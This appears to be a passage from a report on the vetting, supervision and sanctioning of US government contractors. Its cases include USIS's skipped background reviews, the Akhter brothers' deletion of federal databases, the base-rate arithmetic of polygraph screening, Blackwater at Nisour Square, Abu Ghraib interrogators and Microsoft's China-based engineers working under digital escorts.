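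According to the complaint, USIS managers began to skip the review step by March 2008 at the latest. Each morning, a supervisor in western Pennsylvania assigned the day's reports to reviewers. In the evening he released some or all of the reports they had not reached, using software that could mark large numbers of them as reviewed at once. Staff called this "dumping" or "flushing", and in April 2010 the supervisor wrote to his managers that he had "flushed everything like a dead goldfish". Staff ranked reports from 1 to 6 by risk and dumped the simplest first, such as plain records checks, but moved on to harder ones when the company was short of its revenue target. Releases rose at the end of each month, quarter and year.

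By September 2012, USIS had delivered at least 665,000 investigations containing one or more reports that had not received the required review. These investigations made up about 40% of its work over the period.

In April 2011, analysts at the Office of Personnel Management found that four USIS user accounts had released 13,113 reports in about a week, an average of 3,278 each. At that rate, a person working a 40-hour week would spend 44 seconds on each report. According to computer records, USIS reviewers had never opened many of the files. USIS replied that it reviewed everything and blamed software faults, but it kept releasing unreviewed reports for at least another year.

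USIS had several ways to lower the chance that the government would discover the dumping and penalise the company. It stopped dumping while auditors were in the building. If the government returned a case that the supervisor in Pennsylvania had released, managers told staff not to record it as deficient. A second contract was even more useful. Under it, USIS helped the Office of Personnel Management carry out final reviews and close cases, including some of USIS's own. The Justice Department alleged that USIS used this work to learn which types of case federal staff were likely to inspect, and avoided dumping those.

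The government paid USIS about $16 million in performance bonuses for the 2008 to 2011 fiscal years, partly for finishing on time. At least 75% of senior executives' bonuses depended on earnings and revenue, and the chief executive received more than $1 million in bonuses and stock. In January 2011 the company reported that it was submitting 99% of cases before the deadline, the best record in its history. An official who looked only at delivery times would have thought the company was performing at its best during the worst years of the fraud. Clearance targets are still set in days, so the temptation to cheat to meet them remains.

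A USIS executive, Blake Percival, exposed the practice. He says the company fired him in June 2011 for refusing to dump cases. He sued on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a fraud case and share in any money recovered, and the Justice Department later joined the suit. USIS and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 2015. They settled the allegations that year by giving up at least $30 million that they claimed the government owed them, according to the Justice Department. No court found USIS liable.

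The damage to security is harder to establish. The Justice Department accused USIS of skipping reviews. It did not claim that the investigators' reports were false, although Percival alleged that some cases had not been investigated at all. Federal staff later checked some of the dumped files, including all six that the complaint gives as examples. Nobody has published a count of unsuitable people who gained access because a USIS reviewer did not read a report. The clearest remedy was to end the conflict of interest by having only federal employees carry out the final reviews, starting in February 2014.

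### Facts that officials and employers did not use

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a computer technician for a Navy subcontractor, used his work pass to enter the Washington Navy Yard with a shotgun and killed twelve people. He had held a Secret clearance since 2008, when he was in the Navy Reserve, and USIS had carried out the background investigation.

The investigators did not have the full story of Alexis's 2004 arrest, so the Navy official who decided on his clearance did not know enough about his use of a gun. The House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff blamed the missing information partly on the Seattle Police Department, which had a reputation for ignoring requests from background investigators. Federal law required local police to cooperate but set no penalty for refusing, and the Office of Personnel Management had identified about 450 police agencies that did not fully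 comply. The staff did not link Alexis's case to dumping. Their report came from the minority party and focused on USIS, while the Republican staff's report focused on the government's supervision of its contractors.

More warnings came after Alexis had his clearance. Police in Georgia arrested him for disorderly conduct in 2008, and police in Texas arrested him in 2010 after he fired a gun into a neighbour's home. In August 2013 he told police at a hotel in Rhode Island that voices were keeping him awake. His next routine review was not due until 2018. Until then the system relied on Alexis to report his own arrests, or on his employer to pass on what it knew.

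Continuous vetting would probably have caught the 2010 arrest if the Texas police had entered it in a database that the system searches. A search of criminal and credit records could easily have missed the incident at the hotel, because a man who tells police that he hears voices has not committed a crime or missed a loan payment. Catching it would have required a report from someone who knew he held a clearance.

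The British case of Danny Fitzsimons shows the same failure inside a company. ArmorGroup, a security firm owned by G4S, hired Fitzsimons, a former paratrooper, to work in Iraq in August 2009. Within about 36 hours of reaching Baghdad, he shot dead two colleagues, Paul McGuigan and Darren Hoare. An Iraqi court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In 2012 the BBC reported that an earlier security employer had dismissed him for punching a client. It also reported that he had post-traumatic stress disorder and was facing charges in Britain for assault and a firearms offence when ArmorGroup hired him. Someone had also sent G4S emails before he left, warning that he was dangerous. G4S admitted that it had not completed his screening according to its own procedures, but said that its personnel department had not received the emails.

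All this information was in Britain, in English, in the records of courts, doctors and a former employer, so ArmorGroup did not face the obstacles that made Iraqi or Ugandan guards so hard to screen. But Fitzsimons had the military training and earlier work in Iraq that security firms look for, and a firm with posts to fill had a reason to send him quickly.

In 2015 the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to conspiring to hack into the State Department. CyberScoop reported that they committed the crimes while working as contractors for federal agencies. Muneeb received 39 months in prison and Sohaib 24. Both later found jobs at Opexus, a Washington company that hosts data for more than 45 federal agencies. According to Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, Opexus says it made extensive background checks before hiring them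 but has since admitted that the checks did not go deep enough.

A later background check by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, found Sohaib's convictions, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Opexus then dismissed both brothers in a video call on 18 February 2025. It cut off Sohaib's access to its systems but forgot to cut off Muneeb's. Within six minutes Muneeb had locked other users out of a database and begun to delete it. Within hours he had wiped about 96 databases, which held federal investigation files and records of public requests for government documents. He also took 1,805 files from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and tax information on more than 450 people, and he asked an AI chatbot how to clear the system logs.

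Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. He has since written to the court from prison to try to withdraw the plea, Sims reports. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of trafficking in passwords. His maximum sentence is 21 years. The Justice Department scheduled his sentencing for 9 September 2026, and its page on the case also lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December.

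The first check on the brothers missed federal convictions that were on the public record. But the deletions came after Opexus had learned of those convictions and decided the men were a risk. Closing both accounts before the call would have prevented most of the harm, even with the hiring mistake.

### People who change after they join

An insider is someone or something with authorised access that could use it to do harm, on purpose or by mistake. Screening before access is granted can stop an insider who already intends harm or has shown signs of it, but it cannot detect an intention that has not yet formed.

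In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies lessons from personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) draw on past cases to report that most known human insiders began to betray their organisation after joining it. Less often, they joined with hostile intentions. Martin and Mercer give no percentages, and they concede that many established practices in personnel security have only limited evidence behind them.

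The finding has two limitations. It covers only known insiders, and a trained infiltrator may be better at avoiding detection than an employee who becomes angry or runs into debt. Screening may also partly explain the pattern. If entry checks turn away or deter most people who arrive with bad intentions, the remaining insiders will mostly be people who turned later. The finding therefore supports monitoring people after they join, but does little to justify dropping entry checks.

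Martin and Mercer add that insiders typically acquire more access than their job originally gave them. A person may pass a check suited to a modest post, then collect passwords, projects and favours over several years. If he later turns against his employer, he may be able to do far more damage than the original investigator considered.

Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large number of secret National Security Agency documents in 2013, is the best-known and most disputed example. His defenders regard him as a whistleblower who exposed unlawful surveillance, and would object to listing him among people who did harm. Whether screening failed is also disputed. The contractor USIS took part in a background investigation of him in 2011, according to CBS News' *Snowden background check company accused of defrauding gov't*. Federal officials called that check faulty, Fox News' *Feds accuse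 background check contractor of fraud* reported, and the company defended itself.

A better background check in 2011 might not have stopped Snowden, because he may not yet have decided to leak. The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 report on the leak dates his mass downloading from the summer of 2012, shortly after a quarrel with managers. If that is right, an investigator a year earlier might have found little. Snowden has said that his doubts went back to his time at the CIA, before 2010, but doubts about surveillance are not a crime, and he had no reason to mention them in an interview.

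Snowden's case also shows that whether someone turned before or after joining can depend on which joining date is used. He had worked in and around American intelligence for years before he took his last job, at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. In June 2013 he told the South China Morning Post that he had taken that job because it would give him access to information about the National Security Agency's hacking. To the intelligence agencies, he was an employee who had turned, but he joined Booz Allen as an infiltrator with his plan already made. His valid clearance gave the company a reason to trust him.

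### The arithmetic of rare events

Screening would make many mistakes even if the records were complete, the checker were honest and everyone shared what they knew, because it looks for something very rare. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, demonstrated this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who all take a polygraph test.

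The share of alarms that are true depends on three numbers. Let b be the proportion of spies among the people tested, d the proportion of spies who fail the test, and f the proportion of innocent people who fail it. Then:

share of true alarms = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In the council's example, b is 0.001. If the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the spies, d is 0.8 and about 16% of innocent people also fail. The top of the fraction is 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.0008. The bottom is 0.0008 plus 0.999 × 0.16, or about 0.16. The result is about 0.005, so about one in 200 people who fail is a spy.

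An examiner can demand stronger signs of deception before failing anyone. The council worked out the results for both settings:

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The stricter threshold spares more than 1,500 innocent people an investigation or a lost career, but it lets eight of the ten spies through, and 95% of the alarms are still false. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To catch eight spies with only half its alarms false, the test would have to fail no more than eight of the 9,990 innocent people, a false-alarm rate of 0.08% instead of 16%.

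These figures assume an optimistic accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy's result will look more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent person's 90% of the time. The council expected real screening to do worse, because most of the research it reviewed tested people about a specific incident, such as a theft, whereas an examiner who screens employees has to ask general questions about a whole career.

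Even after a second test, most of the people flagged would be innocent. If the 1,606 people who failed at the lower threshold took another test with the same error rates, about six spies and 256 innocent people would fail again, so about one in 40 of those who failed twice would be a spy. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors, which is unlikely. An anxious person will probably be anxious both times, and a spy who has learned to beat the first test may also beat the second.

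The formula applies to any sign that many harmless people share. Large debts may make a person somewhat more likely to sell secrets, but almost no one with large debts does. This is a good reason for adjudicators to look at how a debt arose and what the person did about it. It is also a good reason for the rule in the 2017 guidelines that officials may not act on a polygraph reading alone. The formula would also apply to an AI system that scores interviews, however objective its scores.

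### What screening still achieves

Screening is much better at finding what someone has done than at predicting what he will do. A forged certificate, a conviction for hacking the State Department or a fingerprint that matches an arrest record is rarely a false alarm, because an official can confirm it. This is how the scans in Iraq and the second check on the Akhters succeeded, and how officials in Uganda discovered the false documents. Better records and fuller cooperation from police would therefore do more good than more elaborate lie detection.

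GAO's *Military Operations* (2006) suggests that background checks may also deter some criminals and terrorists from seeking work at American bases. Contractor work may already have given terrorists access to a target, since officials suspected that the men who attacked the destroyer USS Cole in 2000 were contractor employees involved in refuelling it. But GAO does not estimate how many people are deterred, and the number would be very hard to estimate because people who decide not to apply leave no record.

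Deterrence can make a screening programme look worse while reducing the number of spies. Suppose that fear of the polygraph keeps away five of the ten spies in the council's example, and five honest people take their places. At the lower threshold, the test will now catch four spies and still fail about 1,600 innocent people, so one in 400 of those who fail will be a spy, down from one in 200. The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph may deter people who believe in it, or lead them to confess, even if the test is inaccurate. It also warned that officials who believe in the test may relax other precautions.

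Many commanders in Iraq and elsewhere knew that the records were thin and took their own steps to protect their troops. Officials from most of the units GAO spoke to said they routinely searched contractor employees entering and leaving the base, and a majority interviewed some of them before letting them in.

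## Who watches contractors at work, and why does supervision fail?

An officer can order a soldier guarding a gate to join a patrol, but cannot give that order to a contractor's guard, because the guard's employer agreed only to protect the gate and US rules limit armed contractors to defence. The officer can complain about the guard's work, but the complaint may pass through several people before it reaches someone who can act on it.

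### The chain of supervision

Suppose the US Army hires a construction company to build barracks at a base abroad, and the company hires a security firm to guard the site. Only the Army contracting officer who signed the construction contract can change its terms. She may manage many other contracts, often from another country.

The contracting officer relies on a contracting officer's representative at the base, who often has other duties. The representative checks whether enough guards turn up and whether they have the training the contract requires. He reports problems to the contracting officer, but he cannot add tasks or agree a new price.

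The military commander controls who may carry a weapon and issues the rules for using it. Standard contract terms also require contractors' staff to follow the commander's orders on safety, security and dealings with local people. But the commander cannot dismiss a guard and must request the removal through the contracting officer, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Private Security Contractors (PSCs) Operating in Contingency Operations, Humanitarian or Peace Operations* (2011).

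The guard takes his everyday orders from a manager at the security firm, which has no contract with the Army. If the representative finds the guard drunk, the formal complaint goes to the contracting officer, then to the construction company, and only then to the guard's employer. The rules cover subcontractors at every level, but the Army has to enforce them mainly through the prime contractor, the company it hired. The rules do not cover contracts that intelligence agencies sign for intelligence work.

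For contractors who protect diplomats, the ambassador and the embassy's security officer do much of what the commander does on a base.

### Registers and incident reports

The Department of Defense records contractors abroad in the Synchronized Predeployment and Operational Tracker, or SPOT. The department's *DoD Business Rules for the Synchronized Predeployment and Operational Tracker (SPOT)* (2025) requires the contracting officer to enter a new contract within seven days. The company must enter each worker's details at least 15 days before departure and apply for the worker's letter of authorisation at least ten days before. A government official checks the application against the contract, and the contracting officer signs the letter.

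Once abroad, the worker scans his letter at places such as dining halls and airfields, if they have the equipment. The company has one day to record his arrival and three days to record the serial number of any weapon it issues to him there.

Most of this information comes from the company being supervised. A firm that bills for 100 guards but employs only 80 has a reason to leave errors in the register. The scans offer some independent evidence, but someone has to compare them with the bills. The contracting officer is supposed to name her representative in the database, but may leave the field blank if the contract has no representative.

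Incident reports have the same weakness, because they can depend on the guards involved. Companies must make sure their guards report every shot they fire, every attack on them, and any death, injury or damage they cause. The commander's procedures must provide for an independent review and, "if practicable", an investigation. In 2022 the Department of Defense added a requirement that security contractors cooperate with government investigations. But if a guard shoots at a car from a moving convoy and nobody stops, officials may never learn about it unless he or a colleague reports it.

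### What GAO found in 2021

The US Government Accountability Office tried to identify all the Defense Department's security contractors abroad and could not. Its *Private Security Contractors* (2021) reports that none of the department's three data sources could reliably separate guards from other contractors.

Some security work didn't show up in the procurement database because each contract had a single code, for whatever made up most of the purchase. A contract for $1,000 of translation and $500 of guarding would appear only as translation. Similarly, if a construction company hired guards to protect its building site in Afghanistan, its contract could appear only as construction. When GAO searched for contracts coded as physical security, it found some with companies classed under flight training and pet care.

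Job titles did not reliably identify security contractors either. The department treated three titles in SPOT as security work, but GAO found eight more that might qualify. Some "intelligence analysts", for example, were allowed to carry weapons, and GAO could not tell whether the weapons were for their work or only for self-defence. The US command for Africa counted armed contractors as security staff only if their title was "security guard", while American forces in Afghanistan did not record titles.

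These gaps could be dangerous in battle, because a commander planning an attack needs to know whether armed guards are nearby. GAO had already reported concern in 2005 about soldiers and security contractors in Iraq firing on each other.

GAO also found that no senior official was responsible for checking whether the whole system worked. A former official said that about 30 people had once worked on security contractors and related matters, but only two of their posts remained after a reorganisation in 2018 and the closure of a support office in 2020. Responsible Statecraft's *After 20 years, Pentagon still lacks control over hired guns* (2021), an opinion article, adds that the head of the department's office for armed contractors left in September 2019 and nobody replaced him. The director of a body that had certified more than 40 security companies told GAO he no longer had anyone at the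 department to notify about a serious incident.

Supervisors on site had too much to do. In Afghanistan, one supervisor could be responsible for five contracts and 263 armed staff, as well as unrelated duties. Army contracting officials told GAO that relying on these supervisors was not working. GAO also found that about 12% of the people listed as security guards worked for companies that were not on the department's list of certified firms, though some of those companies may have held certificates that the department had not recorded.

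GAO's report shows that the department would have struggled to notice an increase in misconduct by guards. GAO did not measure how often guards misbehaved, so the report cannot show that misconduct had increased.

The department partly accepted all three of GAO's recommendations. In October 2022 it made the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Logistics responsible for monitoring the system. It also planned to define security work more clearly, set up a working group to monitor it and add a field in SPOT to mark security contractors, with target dates between late 2024 and early 2025. An undated GAO update, written before those dates, lists only the appointment as complete.

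SPOT has since improved. The 2025 rules require contracting officers to add a security code to any contract that involves guarding, even if it mainly pays for something else. This should reveal the guards on a building site. Companies must also choose each guard's title from a fixed list. The department had to correct that list in September 2025, two months after revising its guidance on the titles.

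The register may still have other gaps. In a separate 2021 report, GAO found that thousands of quarterly records did not show the contractor's deployment status, and that the department's guidance was unclear about who should fill in the missing information.

### Repeated warnings at the Kabul embassy

In Kabul, officials knew about many of the problems but failed to correct them. In 2007 the State Department hired ArmorGroup North America to guard the American embassy, under a contract worth up to $189 million over five years. The company was an affiliate of the firm that later sent Danny Fitzsimons to Iraq.

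That summer the State Department sent ArmorGroup a cure notice, a formal warning that it could lose the contract unless it fixed its failings. The department listed 14 deficiencies and said the embassy's security was in jeopardy. More warnings followed over the next two years, mostly about staff shortages. In March 2009 inspectors found 18 guards missing from their posts, which ArmorGroup blamed on negligent supervisors.

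The State Department nevertheless renewed the contract in 2008 and 2009. At a Senate hearing in June 2009, a department official acknowledged the deficiencies but said the company's performance on the ground was sound.

On 1 September the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, published photographs and guards' accounts of drunken parties and sexual hazing at the guards' camp. Some supervisors had taken part, and guards said they feared losing their jobs if they refused or complained. The group also reported that nearly two-thirds of the roughly 450 guards were Gurkhas from Nepal and northern India, many of whom spoke little English. English-speaking guards sometimes had to communicate with them by gesture, which would have been a serious problem during an attack.

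Supervision failed partly because officials watched the embassy gates, where they could count guards, while the hazing took place after hours at a camp several miles away. After the scandal, the State Department assigned its own security staff to the camp around the clock. At least eight guards lost their jobs, and the company replaced its local managers.

The absences and the language problem were visible at the embassy itself, however, and supervision failed there because the State Department was reluctant to act. It could not send hundreds of guards home from a city at war before their replacements arrived. In December 2009 it announced it would not renew the contract again, but the company it chose next was not ready in time, and ArmorGroup was still guarding the embassy in 2011. This is an example of the hold-up problem. ArmorGroup could discount the warnings because the State Department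 had no replacement ready, so the expected penalty was small even though the chance of detection was high.

### Confused command at Abu Ghraib

The interrogators at Abu Ghraib worked under an even longer chain of supervision. The Army hired them from CACI through an existing information technology services agreement that an Interior Department office in Arizona managed. The contracting officer therefore worked for another department, thousands of miles from the prison.

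Major General George Fay, who led one of the Army's investigations, found that no trained representative was on site to supervise the contract. A CACI employee had helped write the Army's description of the work it was buying. At the prison, one soldier described an organisation chart that put a CACI employee in charge of a section with soldiers under him. Some witnesses thought contractors were supervising soldiers, and others thought the reverse.

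The confusion mattered because military police guarded the prisoners while interrogators questioned them. If a contractor told a young guard to "soften up" a prisoner, the guard had to know whether this was an order, a request from a colleague or something to report. In an earlier Army inquiry, Major General Antonio Taguba accused a CACI interrogator of encouraging guards to prepare prisoners for questioning in ways the interrogator knew amounted to abuse. CACI denied that its staff had taken part in abuse.

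Minow (2005), in *Outsourcing Power*, a law review article on military contracting, cites an estimate that contractors were involved in more than a third of the improper incidents at Abu Ghraib prison. One contractor, CACI, supplied more than half of the interrogators. These figures do not show that contractors behaved worse than soldiers, because the two groups did different work and many incidents involved guards rather than interrogators. Military command was also confused, because in November 2003 the Army gave an intelligence officer control over the prison, although the military police who ran it had their own commander.

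Subcontracting can also make it harder to establish responsibility. Minow reports that when the Army's inquiry linked a Titan worker to the abuse, the company replied that he worked for one of its subcontractors. In 2009 Congress barred contractors from interrogating the military's prisoners, with limited exceptions.

### Subcontractors in Afghanistan

Two congressional inquiries in 2010 found that the US military often did not know who was guarding its bases and supplies in Afghanistan. The Senate Armed Services Committee examined more than 125 security contracts. In one case, the Air Force hired an American company to build facilities at Shindand air base in western Afghanistan. That company hired ArmorGroup for security, and ArmorGroup recruited guards through two local strongmen.

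Employees nicknamed the two men Mr White and Mr Pink, after characters in the film *Reservoir Dogs*. Mr Pink killed Mr White in a feud, and ArmorGroup then turned to Mr White's brother for guards. In August 2008 American and Afghan forces raided a suspected Taliban meeting at the brother's house in Azizabad. They killed him and seven men who worked as guards for ArmorGroup or its mine-clearing affiliate. The American military had been indirectly paying men its own forces were fighting. Dozens of civilians also died in the raid, although American and United Nations investigators disagreed on the number.

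ArmorGroup's owner said the company had consulted American forces at the base about its guards. If so, someone in the military knew where the guards came from, but that knowledge did not lead the Air Force to stop the arrangement.

The second inquiry, by the Democratic staff of a House subcommittee, examined a $2.16 billion trucking contract that supplied American bases across Afghanistan. The Department of Defense hired eight companies and made them responsible for protecting their own lorries. Many of the companies paid local security firms, which paid or belonged to the warlords who controlled the roads. One commander, known as Ruhullah, dominated the highway between Kabul and Kandahar and charged up to $1,500 per lorry.

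The staff concluded that some of this money probably reached the Taliban, but they could not trace the payments. Trucking companies had reason to exaggerate the extortion because it helped explain their high prices, and the security firms had reason to deny it. The evidence of poor supervision is stronger. Several trucking companies had told military officials about the protection payments, and the officials had done little. The department had also given up its most direct way of finding out who provided security when it made the trucking companies responsible for it.

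A ban on unapproved subcontractors would not have solved the whole problem, because a company that needed Ruhullah's road would still have had to deal with him. The military could have sent soldiers with the convoys, but it had hired trucking companies partly to avoid doing so. Congress later gave the department wider powers to inspect the records of contractors and subcontractors in the region and to end contracts that funded the enemy.

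### Microsoft's digital escorts

A supervisor may watch attentively and still not understand the work. In July 2025, the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Department of Defense computer systems. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft got round this rule by having "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, supervise the foreign engineers.

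In a typical session, an engineer in China explained a repair and sent the commands for it, which the escort entered into the department's system. Many escorts were former military staff with little experience of writing code. An escort's clearance was evidence of loyalty, but not of the ability to read code. Suppose an engineer said that a set of commands would restart a stuck server, but one line also created a hidden account. The escort would see the server restart and might not know that anything else had happened.

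Microsoft defended the arrangement, telling ProPublica that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data, monitored sessions closely and had other safeguards. Fox News reported that the company also said its global support staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, said that escorts worked only in some unclassified systems, but unclassified systems can still hold sensitive military information.

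Microsoft and the department disagreed about whether officials had known. Microsoft said it had disclosed the practice in its security plans. ProPublica obtained the 2025 plan, a 125-page document that mentioned escorts about two-thirds of the way through. In it, Microsoft said that screened staff would accompany "non-screened personnel", but not that some of these people were foreigners working in China. The agency had accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the department, said officials had failed to ask "the perfect question".

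An outside assessor did not prevent the problem either. Microsoft hired and paid a company called Kratos to check its compliance with the government's security rules, as the rules allowed. Microsoft had demonstrated escorting to Kratos but not to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee said Microsoft was paying for the result it wanted, which Kratos strongly denied. The payment creates a conflict of interest much like the one at USIS, whose staff helped close the company's own vetting cases, but the payment alone does not show that Kratos was biased.

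Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department's cloud systems in July 2025. In August the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the department had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust", a milder step than the cure notice ArmorGroup had received in Kabul. ProPublica reported that Hegseth also ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. ProPublica's reporting had revealed an opportunity for spying, but it is harder to establish whether anyone used it.

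The department's new rules in September allowed only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems, which ruled out staff in China. They also required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they opened to foreign workers. Companies must log who took part in each session, their country of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed, according to ProPublica. These logs could help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they will prevent one only if someone who understands the commands reads them in time.

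In December Congress wrote the ban into law, naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that the law also required a briefing to Congress by June 2026, followed by annual briefings for three years. Engineers in other countries could still work under an escort. Before issuing the new rules, the department had said this might be an acceptable risk if foreign staff could only view its systems, but the rules provide for logging the commands those staff run.

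### Nisour Square and the reforms that followed

On 16 September 2007 a Blackwater team working for the State Department opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad, and killed 17 Iraqis. The guards said they had come under attack. FBI investigators later concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified, and prosecutions followed.

Only weeks earlier, a State Department investigator, Jean Richter, had gone to Baghdad to review Blackwater's work and warned the department that the officials who managed the contract had become too close to the company. He also wrote that Blackwater's project manager had threatened to kill him. Embassy officials sided with Blackwater and told the investigators to leave, according to documents that The New York Times published in 2014. More inspectors would have achieved little if the embassy did not support their work.

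Blackwater reported 195 shooting incidents between the start of 2005 and September 2007, about 1.4 a week. The House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff found that Blackwater's guards had fired first in more than 80% of them, although their contract allowed only defensive force. The true number of shootings may have been much higher. One former guard told The Washington Post that his 20-man team alone had averaged four or five a week.

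In October 2007 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ordered State Department security agents to accompany Blackwater's convoys. She also ordered cameras in the vehicles and recordings of radio traffic, and the department expanded its electronic tracking of convoys. Until then, officials investigating a shooting had depended heavily on the guards' statements. These measures let them compare a guard's account with a department agent's, watch the video and check where the convoy had been.

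In December 2007 the State Department and the Department of Defense also agreed on common rules for the use of force and on how to coordinate convoys and investigate incidents. This mattered because soldiers often had to deal with anger caused by another department's contractors.

The reforms needed many more people. The State Department had only a few dozen of its own security agents in Iraq before the shooting and had to bring in others. Putting an agent in every convoy also reduced one advantage of hiring a company, which was that the department did not have to supply the staff itself.

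The 195 incidents are a poor baseline for judging whether the reforms worked. Shootings were harder to hide once agents and cameras were in the convoys, so reports could have risen even if guards were firing less often. Iraq was also becoming less violent. Iraq Body Count, an independent project, recorded about 26,000 civilian deaths in 2007 and about 10,000 in 2008. Guards would probably have fired less in 2008 even without the reforms. In 2009 the State Department replaced Blackwater in Baghdad with another company, which could also have affected the number of shootings. A fair test would compare shootings per convoy on similar routes, using records that did not depend on the guards.

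## What happens to contractors who break the rules?

On Christmas Eve 2006 an off-duty Blackwater guard who had been drinking shot and killed a bodyguard of Iraq's vice-president in Baghdad's Green Zone, the fortified government district. The guard said he had fired in self-defence. Blackwater dismissed him and flew him out of Iraq within two days, and a few weeks later another American contractor hired him to work in Kuwait. US prosecutors considered the case for almost four years before deciding in 2010 not to charge him.

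Dismissal is the quickest sanction and often the only one. By October 2007 Blackwater had dismissed 122 of its guards in Iraq, 28 for incidents with weapons, according to the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff. An employee's departure can also help the firm. Minow records that when an Army report linked CACI staff to the abuse at Abu Ghraib, the company replied in part that the people in question no longer worked for it.

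### The available sanctions

| Sanction | Who decides | Whom it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The employer, sometimes at a commander's request | Individuals | Another firm may hire them |
| Loss of clearance | The government | Individuals and companies | Does not affect work that needs no clearance |
| Withheld payment | The contracting officer | The prime contractor | The state may need the work to continue |
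| Exclusion from future contracts | A designated official in each agency | Companies and individuals | Usually temporary |
| Fraud suit | A court, after a suit by the Justice Department or a whistleblower | Mainly companies | Someone must have made a false claim for money |
| Civil suit by victims | A court | Companies and individuals | Jurisdiction, and special defences for contractors |
| Criminal trial | A court, if prosecutors bring charges | Mainly individuals | Witnesses and evidence are abroad |
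| Court martial | A military court | Civilians accompanying the armed forces | Rare, and legally doubtful for American civilians |

Withholding payment is hard to do in a war, even though it looks like the simplest way to discipline a company. In 2004 the Army threatened to withhold money from Halliburton until the company produced documents to support its bills. Halliburton was also feeding the troops, and in early 2005 the Army decided not to carry out the threat.

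An agency can exclude a company by suspending it during an investigation or by debarring it, usually for up to three years. Either one normally applies across the whole federal government. Officials may exclude a company only to protect the government from an unreliable supplier, not as a punishment. A company that has replaced its managers and tightened its controls can therefore argue that exclusion no longer serves a purpose.

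### Gaps in jurisdiction

Which country's criminal law applies usually depends on where the crime took place. But in occupied Iraq, Coalition Provisional Authority Order 17 gave most foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi legal process for acts they performed under their contracts. Paul Bremer signed the final version in June 2004, just before he handed power to an Iraqi government. The immunity did not cover private crimes, but if a contractor's home government certified that he had acted under his contract, an Iraqi judge had to accept that. The home government could also waive the immunity.

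The immunity ended at the start of 2009, when the United Nations mandate for foreign forces expired and a new agreement gave Iraq jurisdiction over American contractors. An Iraqi court could therefore try Danny Fitzsimons, who shot two ArmorGroup colleagues in Baghdad that August. British courts could have tried him too, because English law has long covered murders that British citizens commit abroad.

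American law had no such general rule. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 lets federal courts try certain civilians for crimes abroad that would carry more than a year in prison at home. It originally covered people working for the Department of Defense or its contractors. The Interior Department managed the contract for CACI's interrogators, so it was doubtful whether the act applied to them. In October 2004 Congress extended it to other departments' contractors whose work supported a Department of Defense mission, but the change could not apply to earlier crimes. Courts martial convicted eleven soldiers over the abuse at Abu Ghraib, but prosecutors never charged a contractor.

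After the Nisour Square shootings in 2007, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover contractors in war zones regardless of which department had hired them, but the Senate never voted on it.

In 2006 Congress opened a second route by allowing courts martial to try civilians accompanying the armed forces in operations such as Iraq, where it had not declared war. The Army used this power in 2008 against Alaa Mohammad Ali, an interpreter with Iraqi and Canadian citizenship whom it accused of stabbing a colleague. The 2000 act did not cover him, because it exempts citizens of the country where the crime takes place. Ali pleaded guilty to lesser charges and was sentenced to five months. The highest military appeals court upheld his conviction in 2012, but it relied on his being a foreigner with few rights under the US Constitution. An American contractor would have a much stronger objection,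 since the Supreme Court ruled in the 1950s that the military could not try soldiers' wives for murder in peacetime.

### The Blackwater prosecution

The Nisour Square case tested the 2004 extension. Prosecutors charged five Blackwater guards in December 2008, and a sixth, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. The guards had been protecting diplomats, so they argued that they had not been supporting the Department of Defense. The prosecution replied that soldiers would otherwise have had to do the guards' work.

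A year later a judge dismissed the case after finding that prosecutors had built much of it on statements that State Department investigators had ordered the guards to make. The investigators had threatened to fire guards who refused, and had promised not to use the statements in a criminal case. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and prosecutors dropped the charges against one of the five guards.

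The trial took place in Washington in 2014, seven years after the shootings, and the government flew in about 30 Iraqi witnesses. The jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and firearms offences. Slatten received a life sentence. The others received 30 years each, mostly because of a law on using machine guns in violent crimes.

In 2017 an appeals court accepted the prosecution's argument on jurisdiction, but ruled that the 30-year sentences were unconstitutionally harsh and that Slatten should have been tried separately. His second trial ended with a hung jury, and he was convicted at a third. A judge sentenced him to life again and cut the other men's sentences to between 12 and 15 years.

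On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four. The White House cited public support for the men and questioned the reliability of an Iraqi investigator. United Nations experts on mercenaries said the pardons violated American obligations under international law. The pardons did not include Ridgeway, the guard who had admitted his guilt and helped the prosecution, and this might make guards less willing to testify in future cases.

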